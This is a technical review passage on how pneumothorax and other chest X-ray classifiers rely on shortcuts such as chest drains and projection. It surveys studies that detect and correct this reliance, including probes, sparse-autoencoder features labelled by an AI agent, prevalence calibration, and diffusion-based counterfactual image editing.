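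Separating these explanations requires recording the size of each pneumothorax and holding the projection fixed. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, a Munich group had done this for 6,434 radiographs of patients lying on their backs. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) used part of that collection to test four algorithms in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*. They measured size as the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall. These are the patients with a pneumothorax on one side.

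| Widest gap | With a tube | Without a tube | Share with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 203 | 69 | 75% |
| 1–2 cm | 162 | 46 | 78% |
| Over 2 cm | 142 | 55 | 72% |

Tubes were about equally common in every size band. In this collection, then, a difference in detection between patients with and without tubes can't come from size, at least as measured in three coarse bands. It can't come from the choice between a standing and a lying radiograph either. (The overall share of tubes says little about other hospitals, because the team chose images of patients lying down partly because tubes are more common in them.)

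A large difference remained. The group's "Algorithm 1", trained on the NIH images, scored 0.767 on pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.601 on those without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports a similar pattern for CheXNet, which did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no tube and improved as the share of patients with tubes rose.

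Rueckel and colleagues also divided the 2,302 control images by whether they showed a tube, and 293 (12.7%) did. This tests the effect of tubes better than the gap among patients with a pneumothorax, because the controls have no pneumothorax whose size or visibility could differ. The AUC fell as the share of controls with tubes rose. When only the controls had tubes, the algorithms trained on public labels could lose all ability to tell the groups apart. Controls with tubes still differ from other controls in other ways, since a patient who has a tube but no pneumothorax is probably ill with something else. Even so, pneumothorax size, posture and projection can explain little of the drop in AUC, and the claim that these algorithms respond to drains is well supported.

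### Outlining the disease

To address this, the Munich group showed the network where the disease is. For "Algorithm 2", people outlined the air-filled space in every positive training image, compared with only 47% for Algorithm 1, and the network learned to locate the space as well as to classify the image.

| | Training images | AUC, all | AUC, with a tube | AUC, without a tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
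| Algorithm 1 | 112,120 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 75,067 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, and it was no longer significant for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm. Rueckel and colleagues attribute the reduction to the outlines and suggest that the method might also suppress unidentified confounders.

But Algorithm 2 also had different training data. More than half of its images came from clinics instead of public collections, and 3.38% came from the same hospital as the test images. The images from that hospital included positives and negatives, both with and without tubes. A network trained on many healthy patients with tubes is less likely to treat a tube as a sign of disease, with or without outlines. To isolate the effect of the outlines, the researchers would have had to train the same network on the same images without them. The suggestion about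 unidentified confounders is reasonable but untested, because the study measured only tubes.

### Other collections and other kinds of model

In *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (2023), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues found the same drain problem in both the NIH images and Stanford's CheXpert, according to Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Several later studies reused the 2023 study's drain labels.

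*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used drains to explain a difference in how well classifiers detect pneumothorax in men and women. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes. On CheXpert, the performance gap was significant when the data kept their natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) and not significant when the team balanced them (p > 0.1). Balancing goes further than measuring a subgroup gap because it tests how much of a behaviour the cue accounts for. The non-significant result doesn't show that the gap vanished, since a balanced sample is usually smaller, which makes any difference harder to detect.

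The pattern also appears in models trained without pneumothorax labels. A vision-language model learns from radiographs and text to place each image close to the text that describes it. In zero-shot classification, a researcher compares a new image with phrases for "disease" and "no disease" and takes the closer one. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, Sourget and colleagues tested six such models, and all six did better on images with drains. This is probably because reports on treated patients mention the drain and the pneumothorax together, so the models can learn the association from the text.

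Three of the six models, including CheXzero and MedCLIP, gave nearly every image a probability close to 0.5. CheXzero and MedCLIP still had ordinary AUCs, but a hospital that used a threshold of 0.5 would get nearly arbitrary decisions from them.

### Probes inside MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues froze MedCLIP's image network and attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, one after each of the network's 16 blocks and one at the end. They trained each probe to predict pneumothorax on the NIH images and measured its confidence as the distance of its output from 0.5.

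The method comes from Boland and colleagues, who planted artificial shortcuts in training images. Noise across the whole image affected a network's early layers, and a red square affected the later ones. A drain is a distinct object, so Pedersen's team expected it to affect the later layers.

Confidence stayed low in all the curves through the first 13 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 on the positive images but stayed below 0.25 on the negative images. The team interprets the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut, but it also occurred in positive images without a drain. A network that detected the edge of the collapsed lung, which is also a localised feature, could produce the same curves. The higher confidence on negative images with drains than on those without is more relevant, although this measure of confidence doesn't distinguish a firm "yes" from a firm "no".

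The same method gave a different result on PadChest, the Spanish collection, where the team compared two makes of X-ray machine. Confidence in a pneumothorax prediction jumped at the third block, which fits a diffuse cue such as scanner noise. The published counts also support a scanner effect, since 78 of the 82 test images with pneumothorax came from Philips machines, while the negatives were split almost evenly between Philips and a second manufacturer, Imaging Dynamics. A model that used only the manufacturer would score an AUC of about 0.73.

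The final probe scored 0.801 on the Philips images, 0.852 on the Imaging Dynamics images and 0.875 on both together. As in Zech and colleagues' study, the pooled score is higher than either separate score. By the same kind of counting, the probe must have ranked Philips positives above Imaging Dynamics negatives at least 94% of the time, compared with 80% for Philips positives and Philips negatives.

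These numbers are uncertain because there are so few positives. Pedersen's team also warns that Imaging Dynamics images have an "R" marker in the corner, so the cue could be that marker, and concludes that the curves can't show whether it is. But a developer who knew from the NIH images that pneumothorax models rely on chest drains, and balanced the PadChest data only for drains, would have left this association in place.

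### Two meanings of "AUC with drains"

On the NIH images, the final MedCLIP probe scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap is much smaller than between the 0.94 and 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported, but the two pairs seem to measure different things. The earlier study divided the pneumothorax cases by whether they had a drain and apparently compared both groups with the same negatives. The MedCLIP study divided the negatives too. Within each of its groups, either every image has a drain or none does, so the drain can't help to rank them.

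An invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one

- 80% of the time if both have drains or neither has,
- 94% of the time if only the sick patient has one,
- 56% of the time if only the healthy patient has one.

This model responds strongly to drains. If sick patients are compared with all the healthy patients, 10% of whom have drains, it scores 0.93 on sick patients with drains and 0.78 on those without. If the healthy patients are also divided by drain status, it scores 0.80 in both groups. A small gap in the MedCLIP design is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on drains.

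### When the drain labels are wrong

All these comparisons depend on knowing which images contain a drain, and most collections don't record it. For the NIH images, people without medical training had marked drains in 3,709 pneumothorax images. The MedCLIP study used those labels for the positives, and for the negatives it used labels from a network that Sourget and colleagues had trained on the same annotations.

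Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the NIH images themselves and found that three of the labels were wrong. The network had recorded "no drain" for these three, but a small drain was visible near a top corner of each. Five images are too few for a useful error rate (the 95% interval for 3 out of 5 is 15% to 95%), and the team may not have picked them at random. The published counts suggest that the network also reported drains that weren't there. It found drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test images, or 46%. The figure in Munich was 12.7%, even though those patients were lying down, and tubes are especially common in such patients.

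Wrong labels can obscure, create or reverse a subgroup gap, depending on which images have the errors. The table shows how the invented model scores within each group.

| Errors in the drain labels | AUC, "drain" | AUC, "no drain" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% of the healthy patients in each group | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 30% of the sick patients in each group | 0.73 | 0.84 |

In the second row, some healthy patients in the "no drain" group do have drains, and the model scores them too high. Some healthy patients in the "drain" group have none, so they are easy to rank below the sick patients. Both errors widen the gap. In the MedCLIP study, only healthy patients had automatic labels, so labelling errors could explain some or all of the measured gap of 0.028.

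The same errors weaken the other tests. If a developer uses faulty labels to balance a training set, the labels will show no correlation between drains and collapsed lungs, but some correlation will remain in the images. A test set matched using those labels has the same problem. A counterfactual image with the drain edited out avoids the need to label every other image, but has its own difficulties.

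### Asking an agent to find the cue

In each of these studies, someone had to suspect that drains were a shortcut before testing for it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to have software identify the shortcut and then train a classifier not to use it.

One experiment made the drain a perfect shortcut by training on 1,152 CheXpert radiographs that showed either a pneumothorax with a drain or neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The score was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers, and only the weights of a simple weighted sum of those numbers were trained.

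To find out what those numbers represent, the team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. This one had 12,288 features and could use 64 at once. Because so few are active for any one part of an image, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, which a person can guess by looking at the images that activate it most.

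The team kept the 120 features that best separated the sick from the healthy training images. For each one, they gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) the five radiographs on which the feature was most active, with the active area highlighted. They did this with two different instructions:

- The "tube agent" was told that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and was asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. It gave 24 features a high enough score to keep.
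- The "spurious agent" was asked whether the feature marked anything that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax. Its instructions never mentioned drains. It kept 38 features, of which 18 were also on the tube agent's list.

The spurious agent found drains without being told about them. It also flagged ECG leads and electrodes near the shoulders, a top border with printed text about portable or upright imaging, side markers, and a black strip along the bottom edge. One would expect these cues from earlier cases in chest radiography, and the team had selected the features because they separated the classes. The findings were not fully independent, though, because the instructions gave medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples of what to look for.

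### Penalising the features

The team then used each agent's features to sort a separate set of images into those with strong and weak signs of the cue. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction v in the space of 768 numbers. If the classifier's weights are w, moving an image along v changes the output in proportion to w · v, so the simplest penalty makes training minimise

loss = L(prediction, label) + λ · (w · v)²

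where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier that ignores the cue has w · v = 0. The team also tried penalising up to several directions at once, and eight worked better than one.

The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when trained on data with drains balanced across sick and healthy patients. Penalising either the tube agent's directions or the spurious agent's directions raised worst-group accuracy to about the balanced level, and above it with some versions of the penalty. The two sets of directions performed similarly.

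Fel and colleagues infer that the shortcut doesn't lie along a single direction, and suggest two explanations. The drain may look different from one image to the next, since it can enter on either side and take different courses through the chest. Or the agents may have found several cues linked to the label, such as other lines and image borders.

The experiment can't distinguish between them. Each agent's set of directions contains 98% of the length of the drain direction that the team had calculated from drain labels, so both penalties removed the drain. Any further benefit from ignoring borders or ECG leads would hardly show, because the four test groups are defined only by pneumothorax and drain. A more direct test would penalise only the 20 features that the spurious agent kept and the tube agent didn't, ideally on patients grouped by borders or leads.

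The scores are also less impressive than "matching balanced training" suggests. Random guessing would get 50% in every group, so 56.0% is poor, and with 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. The method also needed drain labels. The images used to calculate the directions were balanced by drain status beforehand, and the team chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing who has a drain.

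### Telling a coding agent about drains

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician named the cue by asking a coding agent for a pneumothorax classifier that didn't depend on drains. The NIH images have no drain labels for most patients, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public set of annotations. It then used the detector's output to balance the training images and to discourage the classifier from representing drains.

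The partial correlation with drains, the study's measure of reliance, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUC on images without drains rose in every collection, including from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, from 0.701 to 0.898 on radiographs from Nagoya, and from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR. The SIIM-ACR gain is not an external result because, as Rueckel and colleagues note, the collection's outlined cases come from the NIH images. A gain on images without drains at other hospitals is much better evidence than a smaller subgroup gap. The agent changed several things at once, so removing drains may not account for all of the improvement.

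The finished model detected 68% of pneumothoraces without drains and 55% of those with them. This reversed the earlier gap, although by the study's own measure the model hardly used drains. Treated cases may be harder to detect when the model doesn't rely on the drain, because there is less air left to see. A gap of zero isn't the right target either.

The study gives 16% as the share of false alarms that would show drains if drains played no role, which means that its detector found drains in about 16% of the negative images. The labels in the MedCLIP study show drains in 46%, apparently for the same test images and from a detector trained on the same annotations. At least one of the two detectors is therefore badly wrong on patients without a pneumothorax. Neither had much chance to learn what drains look like in those patients, since the NIH annotations cover only patients with a pneumothorax.

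### Correcting the score instead of the network

Most remedies try to stop the network from using the drain. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network alone and correct its output. Their argument is that ordinary training teaches a classifier how common the disease is in each group. If three quarters of the training images with drains show a pneumothorax and only one quarter of those without, the classifier's probabilities will build in that difference. The correction removes it:

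corrected odds = odds × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of sick patients in the image's group, and the result is what the odds would be if half the group were sick. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 to an image with a drain and 0.50 to one without. The odds are 9 and 1. Dividing the first by 3 and multiplying the second by 3 gives odds of 3 for both, or a probability of 0.75, so the two images contain equally strong evidence apart from the drain. The researchers instead fitted a more flexible curve for each group on validation images.

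The training images came from CheXpert, and 75% of the sick patients in them had drains. The test cases were either "aligned" (sick with a drain, healthy without) or "misaligned" (sick without a drain, healthy with one). MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large pretrained networks, and they were left unchanged except for a new classifier on top.

| Network | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
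|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

The DenseNet relied on the drain so heavily that, on misaligned cases, it ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one 77% of the time. After the correction, it scored 0.73 on both aligned and misaligned cases, better than any of the methods that changed the training. The correction only shifts the scores of images with drains relative to those without, so it can't reorder images within either group. The network must therefore have already contained the information behind the 0.73, but the drain's effect on the scores had hidden it.

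Kina and Petersen conclude that diagnostic features remained in the network and that its final layer was the main problem. The first conclusion is slightly too strong. The test balanced only drains, so some of the 0.73 could come from the projection, ECG leads or the borders that the spurious agent flagged.

After the correction, the two pretrained networks scored much higher on misaligned cases than on aligned ones. A drain now seems to count as evidence against a pneumothorax, which suggests the correction overshot. The test sets had only 100 images in total, so the size of the overshoot is uncertain.

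The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The study took its drain labels from a classifier with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the images on which that classifier was most confident. A hospital can't leave out patients because the classifier is uncertain about them. In the example above, recording "no drain" for a patient who has one would multiply the odds by 3 instead of dividing them by 3, making them nine times too high.

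## 2023–2026: Editing one named feature from a text prompt, and what else the edit changes

If software removes a drain from a radiograph and changes nothing else, any change in the classifier's output should come from the drain, because both versions show the same patient, scanner and projection. From 2023 onwards, several teams built editors for this kind of test, and their results depend on the editor as well as the classifier.

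### Pictures first or words first

DeGrave and colleagues' skin-lesion study began with pictures, which dermatologists then described. Similarly, in a 2024 study by Lang and colleagues, a generator found the attributes and an expert panel then interpreted them. This order can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but people may describe the cue badly.

The other approach starts with a text prompt. A researcher names a feature, such as a chest drain, and an editing model adds or removes it. The researcher then checks whether the classifier's output changes. This tests the named feature directly, but it covers only the cues somebody thought to list. The edit must also match what the researcher means by the prompt, which is difficult. A generator trained on hospital images and reports may associate "pneumothorax" with the drain and the look of a bedside radiograph as well as the air around the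 lung.

### How a text prompt changes a radiograph

Most of these editors use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to make images by learning to remove noise. In training, software mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

As the step number t rises, a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At a = 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and a text about the original image, and learns to predict the noise. To create a new image, the software starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this until a clean image remains.

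The text steers each step through a method called guidance. The network makes one prediction with the text and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε(no text) + w · (ε(text) − ε(no text))

Suppose the predictions for one pixel are 0.20 without the text and 0.22 with it. With w = 15, the software uses 0.50.

Editing a real radiograph requires a way to hold on to the patient. One method has three steps:

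1. The software makes a series of noisier and noisier copies of the radiograph.
2. For each copy, it calculates and records the exact random part that leads back to the next cleaner copy. Replaying this record with the original text and no guidance returns nearly the original image.
3. It replays the record with a new text, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", the usual wording for a normal chest radiograph.

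The recorded noise keeps the ribs and heart roughly in place while the guidance pushes the picture towards the new text.

### Why one mask is not enough

In *RadEdit* (2023), Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 radiographs from MIMIC, the NIH and CheXpert. Drains and collapsed lungs occur together in such data, and the model learned the association. When the team tried to remove a pneumothorax with LANCE, an existing method that uses only text, it also removed the drain and reduced the contrast. Using it to remove signs of COVID-19 changed the laterality markers. In a classifier test using those images, both the disease and the suspected shortcut would have changed.

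Another method, DiffEdit, identifies the region the text refers to and edits only that region. Its regions overlapped poorly with the pneumothoraces that people had outlined (18.4, where 100 is a perfect match) and often included the drain. Even a correct outline can leave a visible seam, because only the area inside it changes.

RadEdit uses two masks. The *edit mask* covers what must change, and the software applies guidance from the text prompt only there. The *keep mask* covers what must stay, and the software restores the original version of that area after every step. Outside both masks, the model regenerates the image without the text prompt, so it can adjust the shading and hide the seam. The software applies the keep mask last, so a drain inside that mask survives even where it crosses the collapsed lung being edited.

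To measure how far an edit disturbed the anatomy, the team added fluid in the lungs (oedema) to healthy radiographs and ran a program that outlines the lungs. The outlines should still match the originals. The match score was 95.5 before any edit, 93.9 after RadEdit and about 80 after text-only editing. RadEdit's score fell to 86.2 when it used an older way of recording the noise.

### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

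Pérez-García and colleagues then tested a pneumothorax classifier trained on CANDID-PTX, where only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such images, too few for a useful estimate, so the team used RadEdit to make 628 by erasing the pneumothorax from images that showed both. For comparison, they tested a more robust model trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains as well as classify the image, much like Rueckel and colleagues' Algorithm 2.

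For a similar test of two COVID-19 detectors, RadEdit erased the signs of disease from 2,774 radiographs of Valencia patients, leaving everything outside the boxes around those signs unchanged. One detector's negative training images came from MIMIC, and the other's came from Valencia, like its positive images.

| Model | Accuracy, real test images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ordinary training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
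| Pneumothorax, trained with outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, negatives from MIMIC | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, negatives from Valencia | 74.4% | 76.0% |

All the edited images should count as healthy, so the last column shows the share that each model correctly classified as healthy. The ordinary pneumothorax model still classified 82% of the edited images as showing a pneumothorax.

That figure would mean little if RadEdit had often left some of the pneumothorax behind, but the sturdier model's results help rule this out. It judged 81.7% of the same images free of pneumothorax, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 64% of the images, and failed edits are unlikely to explain those disagreements. The sturdier model's remaining errors could come from incomplete edits or, as the team suggests, from some remaining reliance on drains.

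The Valencia detector's 76.0% is also informative, because a detector that only recognised the positive collection would have called almost every edited image positive. DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia data had not ruled out that shortcut.

The team concludes that the ordinary pneumothorax classifier detects drains, but the experiment supports the slightly broader claim that the rest of the picture was enough for a positive result once the pneumothorax was removed. The edited images kept the drain along with any ECG leads, the projection and whatever else marks a treated patient, so they don't show which of these mattered. Isolating the drain's effect requires removing it and leaving the disease in place.

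### Removing the drain and keeping the disease

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, built an editor for this, called FastDiME. It replaces the text with a second classifier that has learned to recognise one object, such as a drain. The software adds noise to the radiograph and begins to clean it up again. At each step it estimates the finished picture from the noisy one by rearranging the mixing formula:

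estimate of x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · ε) / √a

It then calculates which changes to this estimate would make the object classifier more confident that there is no drain, and shifts the picture that way, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Halfway through, it starts to copy the original back wherever the two pictures hardly differ, which limits the edit to a small region without anyone drawing a mask. The object classifier could itself confuse drains with pneumothorax, so the team trained it only on images of sick patients.

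They measured a disease classifier's reliance on the object as the average absolute change in its predicted probability when FastDiME removes the object from images that have it and adds it to images that don't. To check the measure, they trained disease classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the sick patients had the object. At 50%, the object was as common in healthy patients as in sick ones.

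| Disease | Object | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The measure rises with the association in all three cases. The skin-lesion row also gives a measured effect of removing rulers, which the ruler story lacked, though for different networks. When every malignant training image had a ruler, removing the ruler lowered the estimated probability of cancer by 0.15 on average, and the AUC on balanced images was 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the classifier trained on balanced data. A network will learn to use rulers if they are associated strongly enough with malignancy in the training data, but this doesn't show that the association in the Stanford data was strong enough.

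The values in the last column are not zero, although those classifiers had no reason to prefer the object. For pacemakers, the average absolute change was 0.12, but the average signed change was only −0.01 for removal and −0.02 for addition, so the edits seem to have moved the output in both directions. A value of 0.15 is therefore hardly evidence that a classifier relies on pacemakers, though it would be evidence of reliance on drains.

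The rows also can't be compared because the edits did not work equally well. Weng and colleagues report that their edits moved the object classifier's confidence by 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and only 0.22 for drains. The reliance scores in the 100% column fall in the same order, and dividing each by the matching confidence change gives similar ratios of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.58. This calculation is crude because the two sets of figures may come from different images, but it suggests that the drain's low score reflects weak editing as much as weak reliance.

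Removing drains seems to have been harder than adding them. For the classifier trained with a 100% association between drains and pneumothorax, adding a drain raised the predicted probability by 0.22, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The classifier clearly relied on drains, since its AUC was 0.98 on images with the training association and 0.65 on balanced ones. A researcher who looked only at the removals could have missed this.

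### Adding a disease to a healthy chest

The named cue can also be a disease. Cooke and colleagues asked whether a classifier treats one disease as a sign of another, for instance by raising its score for hernia when the heart is enlarged. Their editor, RoentMod, combines a standard image-to-image program with RoentGen, an existing generator trained on MIMIC's radiographs and reports. Without using masks, it adds moderate noise to a healthy patient's radiograph, then removes the noise guided by a prompt such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

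A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited images without seeing the prompts. They rated 93% as realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images for six of the eight prompts. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the finding was present in only 76% and 70% of images.

The readers also recorded findings that were not in the prompt. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images prompted for oedema, which makes medical sense because a failing heart often causes oedema. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other prompt, including hernia and lung mass.

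The team then ran four existing chest X-ray models on healthy radiographs and their edited versions. They converted each model's score to a percentile, to make models with different scales comparable, and took the median change. All four models raised their scores for findings that the prompt hadn't mentioned. With Ark+, a large general-purpose model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

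Some of the change in the models' scores is a correct response to the edit. If the oedema prompt enlarges the heart in 92% of images, a model that then reports an enlarged heart is right. Using the median helps with the other prompts, because a finding present in fewer than half the images shouldn't change the median much by itself. A large rise in the hernia score after adding a mass is harder to justify. The team therefore compared the models' scores with how often the readers had seen each pair of findings together.

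Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on real NIH images plus 136,000 synthetic ones. Its scores for unrequested findings moved much less. Compared with a public model trained only on NIH images, its AUC on the Spanish PadChest collection rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for pneumonia and from 0.80 to 0.91 for hernia, but fell from 0.86 to 0.85 for lung mass. The gains may have come from removing a shortcut, or from the synthetic images carrying information from a second hospital, since RoentGen had learned from MIMIC. Each synthetic image had only one requested finding, and the classifier developed a new tendency to underrate a disease when another was present.

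### Turning the beam around

Projection affects the whole image, so a mask can't isolate it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text prompt with the image's recorded projection, the patient's age and sex, and whether there is fluid around the lung (an effusion). Its generator, RadCF, learns a reversible path between radiographs and noise. To edit an image, RadCF follows the path to noise using the true facts, switches AP to PA or the reverse, and follows the path back.

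The team trained effusion classifiers on NIH images at ten strengths of association between effusion and projection. At the strongest, 81% of the PA images and 0.6% of the AP images showed an effusion, the reverse of the usual hospital pattern. They then switched the projection of each test image. The change rate, the share of images whose yes-or-no prediction changed, rose from 11% at the weakest association to 47% at the strongest.

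They argue that ordinary accuracy measures would have missed this because the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, but a drop of that size is itself a warning. Based on the published counts, a model using only the projection would score about 0.96 on test images with the same association as the training set where it was strongest. The lower scores suggest that the real test images lacked that association. A developer whose test set shared it would have had less warning.

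The team next tried to fix the classifier by doubling the training set with projection-flipped copies, so that each patient appeared in both views with the same label. They compared this with two other remedies at the strongest association.

| Training | Change rate | AUC, real images | AUC, flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 |
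| Ordinary image variations | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| Adding flipped copies | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 |

The untreated rate of 59.3% is higher than the 47% in the earlier test at the same strength, but the rate varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 19.7 percentage points).

The low change rate alone is weak evidence, because a classifier that called every image negative would have a change rate of zero. But the AUC on flipped images rose from 0.531 to 0.683, which rules out that explanation. Retraining made the classifier much less dependent on projection, but it barely improved the detection of effusions on real images, where repeating the rare combinations did slightly better. At the weakest association, the flipped copies didn't reduce the change rate (0.085, compared with 0.070 untreated).

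### Changes nobody asked for

To measure what else an edit changes, Xing and colleagues ran classifiers for sex, projection and age on 1,000 edited NIH images. They asked SDXL, a text-to-image model, to change only the effusion, without a mask. After the edit, the classifiers matched the patient's recorded sex in 68% of images and the recorded projection in 75%. With RadEdit's masks, the figures were 97% and 99.5%. If a disease classifier's output changed after the SDXL edit, the effusion would be only one possible cause.

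RadCF has a milder version of the problem. After RadCF switched the projection, an effusion classifier's output matched the original label in 73% of images, compared with 83% after an age edit. Some of the gap may come from using a separate classifier for the new projection. The rest could be because the switch added or erased some fluid, in which case a changed diagnosis would be correct.

A generator also leaves its own trace in the images it produces. Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast and sharpness detectives on 1,000 real MIMIC radiographs with no findings and 943 that RoentGen had produced from the prompt "No finding". The contrast detective scored an AUC of 0.05 with the real images as the positive class, so it ranked a synthetic image above a real one 95% of the time. The sharpness detective separated them less well, with an AUC of 0.37. The synthetic images looked convincing,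 and RoentGen had trained on MIMIC, so the difference can't come from imitating another hospital.

Those images were wholly synthetic. RoentMod uses RoentGen's network but starts from a real radiograph and adds only moderate noise, so its trace may be fainter. If a trace remains, it affects every comparison between an original and its edited version. The two largest models that Cooke and colleagues tested tended to report oedema whatever finding the prompt had added. That could be a shortcut, or a response to oedema that RoentMod had also added or to a slight change in contrast across the lungs.

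A model could also learn the trace as a new shortcut during retraining. RoentMod's synthetic collection had 10,000 healthy images and 160,000 with a requested finding, so looking generated predicted disease. The gains on real images from other hospitals suggest this did little harm overall.

An unchanged output does not prove that the classifier ignores the cue, because a failed edit also leaves the output unchanged. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove an effusion, its success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47%, depending on which of six independent classifiers was used to measure it. The six classifiers ranked the editing methods very similarly, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any single success rate. As an invented example, if a classifier changes its decision 80% of the time when a drain is actually removed, and the edit works on 45%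 of images, the decision will change on 36% of them. The rate will be the same for a classifier that changes its decision 40% of the time if the edit works on 90% of images.

### Controls for an edit

The most useful control is a sham edit, which passes the image through the same generator without asking for any change. Suppose a classifier gives an original radiograph a probability of 0.30, a sham-edited copy 0.42 and a copy with an added drain 0.55. The drain accounts for 0.13 of the 0.25 rise, and the rest comes from passing the image through the generator.

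Xing and colleagues tested their generator with sham edits and found that one version distorted NIH images around the lungs even when it had nothing to change. Adapting the part of the network that compresses and rebuilds the image cut the distortion score from 0.092 to 0.015. When they tested the effusion classifiers, however, their controls were ordinary alterations such as mirroring, small shifts and brightness changes. These alterations changed predictions at about the same rate at every strength of association, which shows that the biased classifiers were not simply fragile. Ordinary alterations contain no generator trace, so they can't measure its effect. The low change rates at the weakest association are better evidence about the trace's effect, because the same generator had edited those images too.

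A related check is to undo the edit and compare the result with the original, but information hidden in the edited image can make the reversal succeed, as with CycleGAN. A different check is to run a reference classifier, a model known to rely on the disease, on the edited images. If it gives the expected answer, as Pérez-García's more robust models mostly did, the edit probably worked.

Testing with a second generator guards against circular results, because a classifier trained on one generator's flipped images might learn to ignore that generator's particular way of flipping them. Xing and colleagues therefore made the training copies with one version of RadCF and tested with another. The two versions share a method and appear to start from the same pretrained network, so they may also share faults. A different kind of editor, such as FastDiME, would be a more independent check for the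 cues it can edit.

Filtering edits automatically takes less work. Pérez-García and colleagues used a model that links radiographs to text and discarded any edit whose change in the image did not match the change in the wording. They warn that this model may have its own biases and doesn't catch the seams and distortions that other editing methods produce.

Expert readers can notice an enlarged heart that the prompt didn't request, but they need real images mixed in with the edited ones. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that they included none, so it is unclear how many unedited radiographs the same two readers would have called unrealistic. Readers also can't report differences they can't see, and running the contrast and sharpness detectors on the originals and their sham-edited copies would help find some of these, because the detectors separated real radiographs from convincing synthetic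 ones.
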